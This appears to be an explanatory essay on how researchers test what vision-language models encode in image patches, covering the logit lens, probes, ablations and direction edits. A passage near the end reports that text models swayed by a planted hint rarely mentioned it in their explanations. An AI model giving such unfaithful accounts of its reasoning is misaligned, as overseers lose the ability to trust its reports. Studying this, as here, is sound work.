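Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with language in the earlier layers, but LatentLens found readable words from the input onwards. Both results could be right. An autoencoder for layer 2 contains only directions learned from text at layer 2, while LatentLens can match a visual token at layer 2 with text from layer 16. The models also differ, and Venhoff and colleagues scored whole images, not patches. Either way, failing to find a fitting word with one method is weak evidence that the content is absent.

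### Words the model expects next

The logit lens can also return the word the model predicts next instead of a word for the patch's content, as when it returned "potato" for the printed word "couch". It also returned "Tomato" in another case, which Krojer and colleagues describe as a correct prediction from the printed text.

A next-word prediction is harder to detect when it is correct than when it is wrong. If the next printed word falls inside the marked square, an annotator in the invented study would have to accept it, because the rule covers the neighbouring patches. The same problem could occur in photographs without text. If a vector on a patch of a fire hydrant encodes "fire", the lens might return "hydrant", and nobody could tell from the match that the lens had completed a phrase.

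Pictures of text are useful for testing what a match shows because the researcher knows where each word is. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) applies the logit lens at every layer and records when the words drawn in a patch enter that patch's top five tokens. For comparison, it also tracks words from elsewhere in the same image. If the lens mostly returned the next printed word, those comparison words would also appear often.

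### How precise a label can be

When Krojer and colleagues retrained a projector with a new random seed, only about half of LatentLens's top five neighbours for a patch stayed the same, but the share of interpretable visual tokens rose by just 0.4 percentage points. The new words were still closely related to the ones they replaced. On average, 2.1 of the five neighbours stayed the same when the projector was reduced to a single linear layer, and 1.8 stayed the same when the training data was one-sentence captions.

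Suppose one training run returns "belfry", "tower", "clocks", "steeple" and "stone" for a patch, and another that differs only in its seed returns "tower", "spire", "clocks", "church" and "bell". Both lists support reading the patch as part of a church tower. They give little reason to label it "belfry" in particular, because that word appears in only one of them. A researcher who wants a precise label should check that it still appears after retraining, or report only what most of the five words have in common.

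Despite the instability, each list could be an accurate reading of its own model, because retraining produces a different projector. LatentLens also draws from a very large collection with many near-synonyms, and a slight change in a vector can reorder words whose scores are almost equal. The logit lens draws from a smaller vocabulary, so its overlap between seeds could be higher or lower.

### Estimating what a vector carries

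A probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal state, can detect content that never reaches the top five. Veikherman and colleagues' probe does this for colours, materials and shapes. But probes can also miss content that is there, or give the right answer based on a misleading clue.

Veikherman and colleagues allow for this by changing the picture. Take the images that the model answered wrongly, and let *a* be the share in which the probe finds no evidence for the right answer. Let *b* be the same share after the researchers make the evidence harder to see, for instance by blurring the object. The share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence is then at least

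$$1-\frac{a}{b}$$

For LLaVA 1.6, the probe finds nothing in 15.6% of the errors (*a*), and the published lower bound of 77.5% implies that it finds nothing in about 69% of the degraded images (*b*). The bound assumes that the probe would find nothing at least as often if the evidence were truly missing. If a share *u* of the errors had no encoded evidence, the probe would then find nothing in at least 0.69*u* of all the errors. Since the actual figure is 15.6%, *u* can't be much above 22%. The calculation fails if degrading an image disrupts the probe more than a real absence of evidence would.

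Encoded evidence is useful only if the model can draw on it. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by increasing the model's attention to the object's region. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the evidence as when it had not, which suggests that the probe detects something the model could use but had not used in those answers.

### Removing the patches

Neo and colleagues tested more directly whether LLaVA 1.5 uses an object's visual tokens to describe it, with ablations that replaced visual tokens before they entered the language model. Replacing the tokens for the object's patches and the ring around them, 33 on average, removed 72% of the correct mentions of the object from the descriptions, while replacing 40 random tokens removed 2%.

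They also made a harder comparison with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each visual token contributes to a "yes" when the model is asked whether the object is there. Replacing the 40 visual tokens that had the highest estimates removed 49% of the mentions, still fewer than replacing the object and its ring did.

The filtered dataset contained 4,318 images, but the LLaVA 1.5 percentages for descriptions seem to come from far fewer. They are all multiples of 1/39 (28 of 39 is 71.79%), except those for the random baseline, which are multiples of 1/41. If each percentage comes from about 40 descriptions, the 95% interval around 72% runs from roughly 56% to 83%, and the interval around 2% reaches 13%, so the difference is still clear. LLaVA-Phi, a related model, showed the same pattern, with 83% for the object and its ring and 9% for 40 random visual tokens.

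This is good evidence that LLaVA's information about an object enters the language model at and around the object's own patches. It doesn't show that the model uses the decoded word. Replacing a whole vector removes everything in it, including colour, shape and texture, so the description would suffer whichever of these the model relied on. The replacement also happens before the first layer, where the logit lens returns nothing meaningful. The object's name is easiest to read about 25 layers later, and the experiment never removes the name alone.

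A logit-lens reading doesn't always reflect what is in its patch. In the apple photograph, the lens gave number words for background patches, and these words remained after Neo and colleagues ablated the visual tokens there. The words therefore can't have depended on what those tokens contained at the input. They may have come from other patches through attention, or from the language model's own biases.

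The description didn't change either, but this doesn't establish that LLaVA didn't use the numbers. They were still present in the later layers, where the model could have used them, and a description doesn't have to mention how many apples there are. A better test would be to ask "How many apples are there?" and remove the number at the layer where it appears.

### When the answer reads the patch

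A word that becomes readable only after the model has finished using a patch can't have contributed to the answer in that form. Researchers can therefore compare the layers where a word is readable with the layers where the answer depends on the patch. To find the layers where the answer depends on the object, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object and its ring to the last input position, where the model begins its answer. On 100 questions, blocking layers 1 to 10 had no effect. Blocking layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its normal level, and blocking layers 21 to 31 reduced it to 89%.

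The strongest effect came slightly before layer 25.7, the average layer at which the lens found most object names in the other experiment. LLaVA may get much of the information it uses about an object before the object's name is easiest to read. This is only suggestive, because the windows overlap and the two experiments used different images. Information from the object could also still pass through the words of the question, and blocking at every layer reduced performance only to 67%.

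*VLMs Read Aloud* makes a tighter version of this comparison for printed text in Qwen3-VL. It cuts attention from the question and answer to the text in the image one layer at a time, and uses the logit lens to find the layers where the characters become words. To test whether the model would answer differently if it had the words earlier, it copies visual tokens from layers 30 to 34, after the characters have become words, back into layers 12 to 20. It also applies the lens during the same run that produces the answer, and separates correct answers from wrong ones. If the right word were equally readable in both groups, its readability couldn't explain why some answers were wrong.

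### Editing along the direction of a word

Jiang and colleagues' subtraction comes closer to testing the reading itself, because it targets one object. With *t* as the vector for the object's name, it changes the vector *k* at every patch where the two point at least partly the same way:

$$k' = k-\alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

With *α* at 1, the edit removes exactly the part of *k* that lies along *t*. For LLaVA, *α* is 3.5, which reverses that part and makes it 2.5 times as large, so a component of 2 becomes −5. The edit therefore pushes the vector away from the object's name as well as removing the original component. A caption could lose the word because of that push even if the model had made little use of the original component.

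An edit meant to remove all of a caption's hallucinated objects at once eliminated 73% of them for LLaVA. The share of correctly detected objects barely changed, so the edit didn't simply damage the captions. But the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell only from 14.6% to 11.2%. It would have fallen to between 4% and 5% if nothing had replaced the removed objects, so new hallucinations probably replaced many of them.

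For these tests, human annotations identified the hallucinated objects. Jiang and colleagues then used the logit lens's probabilities to choose which objects to remove, and reduced hallucinations by up to 25.7%. This shows that lens readings can be useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence about any single reading, for two reasons. First, the vector *t* comes from a middle layer, so it isn't the row of the output matrix that the lens uses to score the word. Second, the edit rarely removed objects that are really in the picture, even though the lens gives them higher probabilities than hallucinated ones. A real object may have left information in many other directions that the edit didn't change.

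Jiang and colleagues also chose the layers and strength of the edit to maximize its effect. That is sensible for removing hallucinations, but it makes the result weak evidence of how much the captions depend on those vectors under an ordinary edit.

### When training rewards the match

A high match rate in LLaVA 1.5 is interesting partly because nothing in its training rewarded readable visual tokens. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* changes this. It adds a term, the logit lens loss, to the usual training objective. For an object such as a cat, with *p*ₛ as the probability that the lens gives "cat" at patch *s* in the last layer, the term is

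$$L=-\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{s\ \text{in box}}\log p_s\;-\;\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{s\ \text{outside}}\log(1-p_s)$$

Here *n*ᵢₙ and *n*ₒᵤₜ are the numbers of patches inside and outside the box that annotators drew around the cat. A patch inside the box adds 4.6 to the first sum if its probability of "cat" is 1%, and 0.1 if it is 90%. Training therefore raises the probability of "cat" inside the box and lowers it outside.

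One measure divides an object's average lens score inside its bounding box by its average over the whole image. Ordinary fine-tuning did not improve this ratio, but adding the new training term roughly tripled it. Because the term rewards the model for almost exactly what the ratio measures, the increase mainly shows that the training succeeded. A match rate based on object labels would have the same problem. The boxes also contain background, so the term rewards the model for a "cat" reading on a patch of grass in the corner of a cat's box.

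Tests that don't use the lens give better evidence about the model. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* asked models to write the coordinates of an object's centre, using object categories absent from the training data. LLaVA's median error was 9.2 pixels with the new term and 13.0 with ordinary fine-tuning alone. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture, its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 92.4%. But on two broader tests of image question answering, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL gained only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The training made the models' visual tokens far easier to read and helped the models locate objects, but it didn't make them much better at answering questions in general.

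Researchers studying such a model should concentrate on readings that its training did not reward. For a patch on a cat's face, "whiskers" in an earlier layer would be more informative than "cat" in the last layer.

### What would count against a reading

A researcher who claims that the lens returned "kettle" because of the kettle in that patch should be able to name a result that would make her withdraw the claim. For example, she could replace the kettle with a toaster, leave the rest of the kitchen unchanged, and apply the lens again. If it still returns "kettle" on that patch, the word came from the rest of the scene or from the model's learned associations, and her original reading was wrong even though the word matched the picture.

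Claims that a model uses the information in a reading need a different test. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for such claims and applies it to text models that explain their own answers. A hint that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the hint. Eftekharizadeh asks whether the computation that produces the explanation still depends on the hint.

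In one model, Eftekharizadeh could recover the hinted option very accurately from a direction in the internal vectors. Editing the vectors along this direction changed the model's predictions for its explanation more than editing them along a random direction with similar geometry. This would usually be accepted as evidence that the model uses the information, but most of the effect didn't depend on which option the hint had named. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which no longer carried the hint's identity, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

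The same control would suit image patches. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether LLaVA uses the information that the lens reads as "bench". She fits a bench direction by comparing patches that show benches with patches that don't. She then removes it from the bench patches of new photographs and asks LLaVA what the person in each one is sitting on. The probability of "bench" falls by 30 percentage points. When she repeats the test with a direction fitted to shuffled labels, the probability falls by 20 points, so only 10 points depend on the direction being about benches. Eftekharizadeh requires the shuffled-label direction to reproduce less than 50% of the effect, even at the upper end of a 95% interval. Here it reproduces 67%, so the claim that LLaVA uses the information fails. If the shuffled-label direction had lowered the probability by only 3 points, the claim would probably have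 passed.

Three of the paper's other rules would also apply to her study:

- She chooses the layer by how well she can recover "bench" there in separate photographs, never by where the edit changes the answer most.
- She reports how far each edit moved the vectors, because removing two directions of equal length can change a vector by very different amounts.
- She analyses the final set of photographs once, and doesn't replace a failed test with a new one on the same photographs.

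The 50% limit is a convention, and the standard comes from a single study of four fairly small text models. Passing the standard isn't proof either. One of the four models passed on one measure, but the real and scrambled edits had moved its vectors by different amounts, so the paper reports the result with that caveat.

A failed test doesn't show that the model ignores the information. LLaVA could store "bench" in several directions, or use it at a layer that the researcher didn't edit. Eftekharizadeh would want the researcher to report that use was "not established" at that layer with that edit. The same wording fits the real objects that LLaVA still mentioned after Jiang and colleagues' subtraction. LLaVA clearly gets them from the picture, since it describes them correctly.
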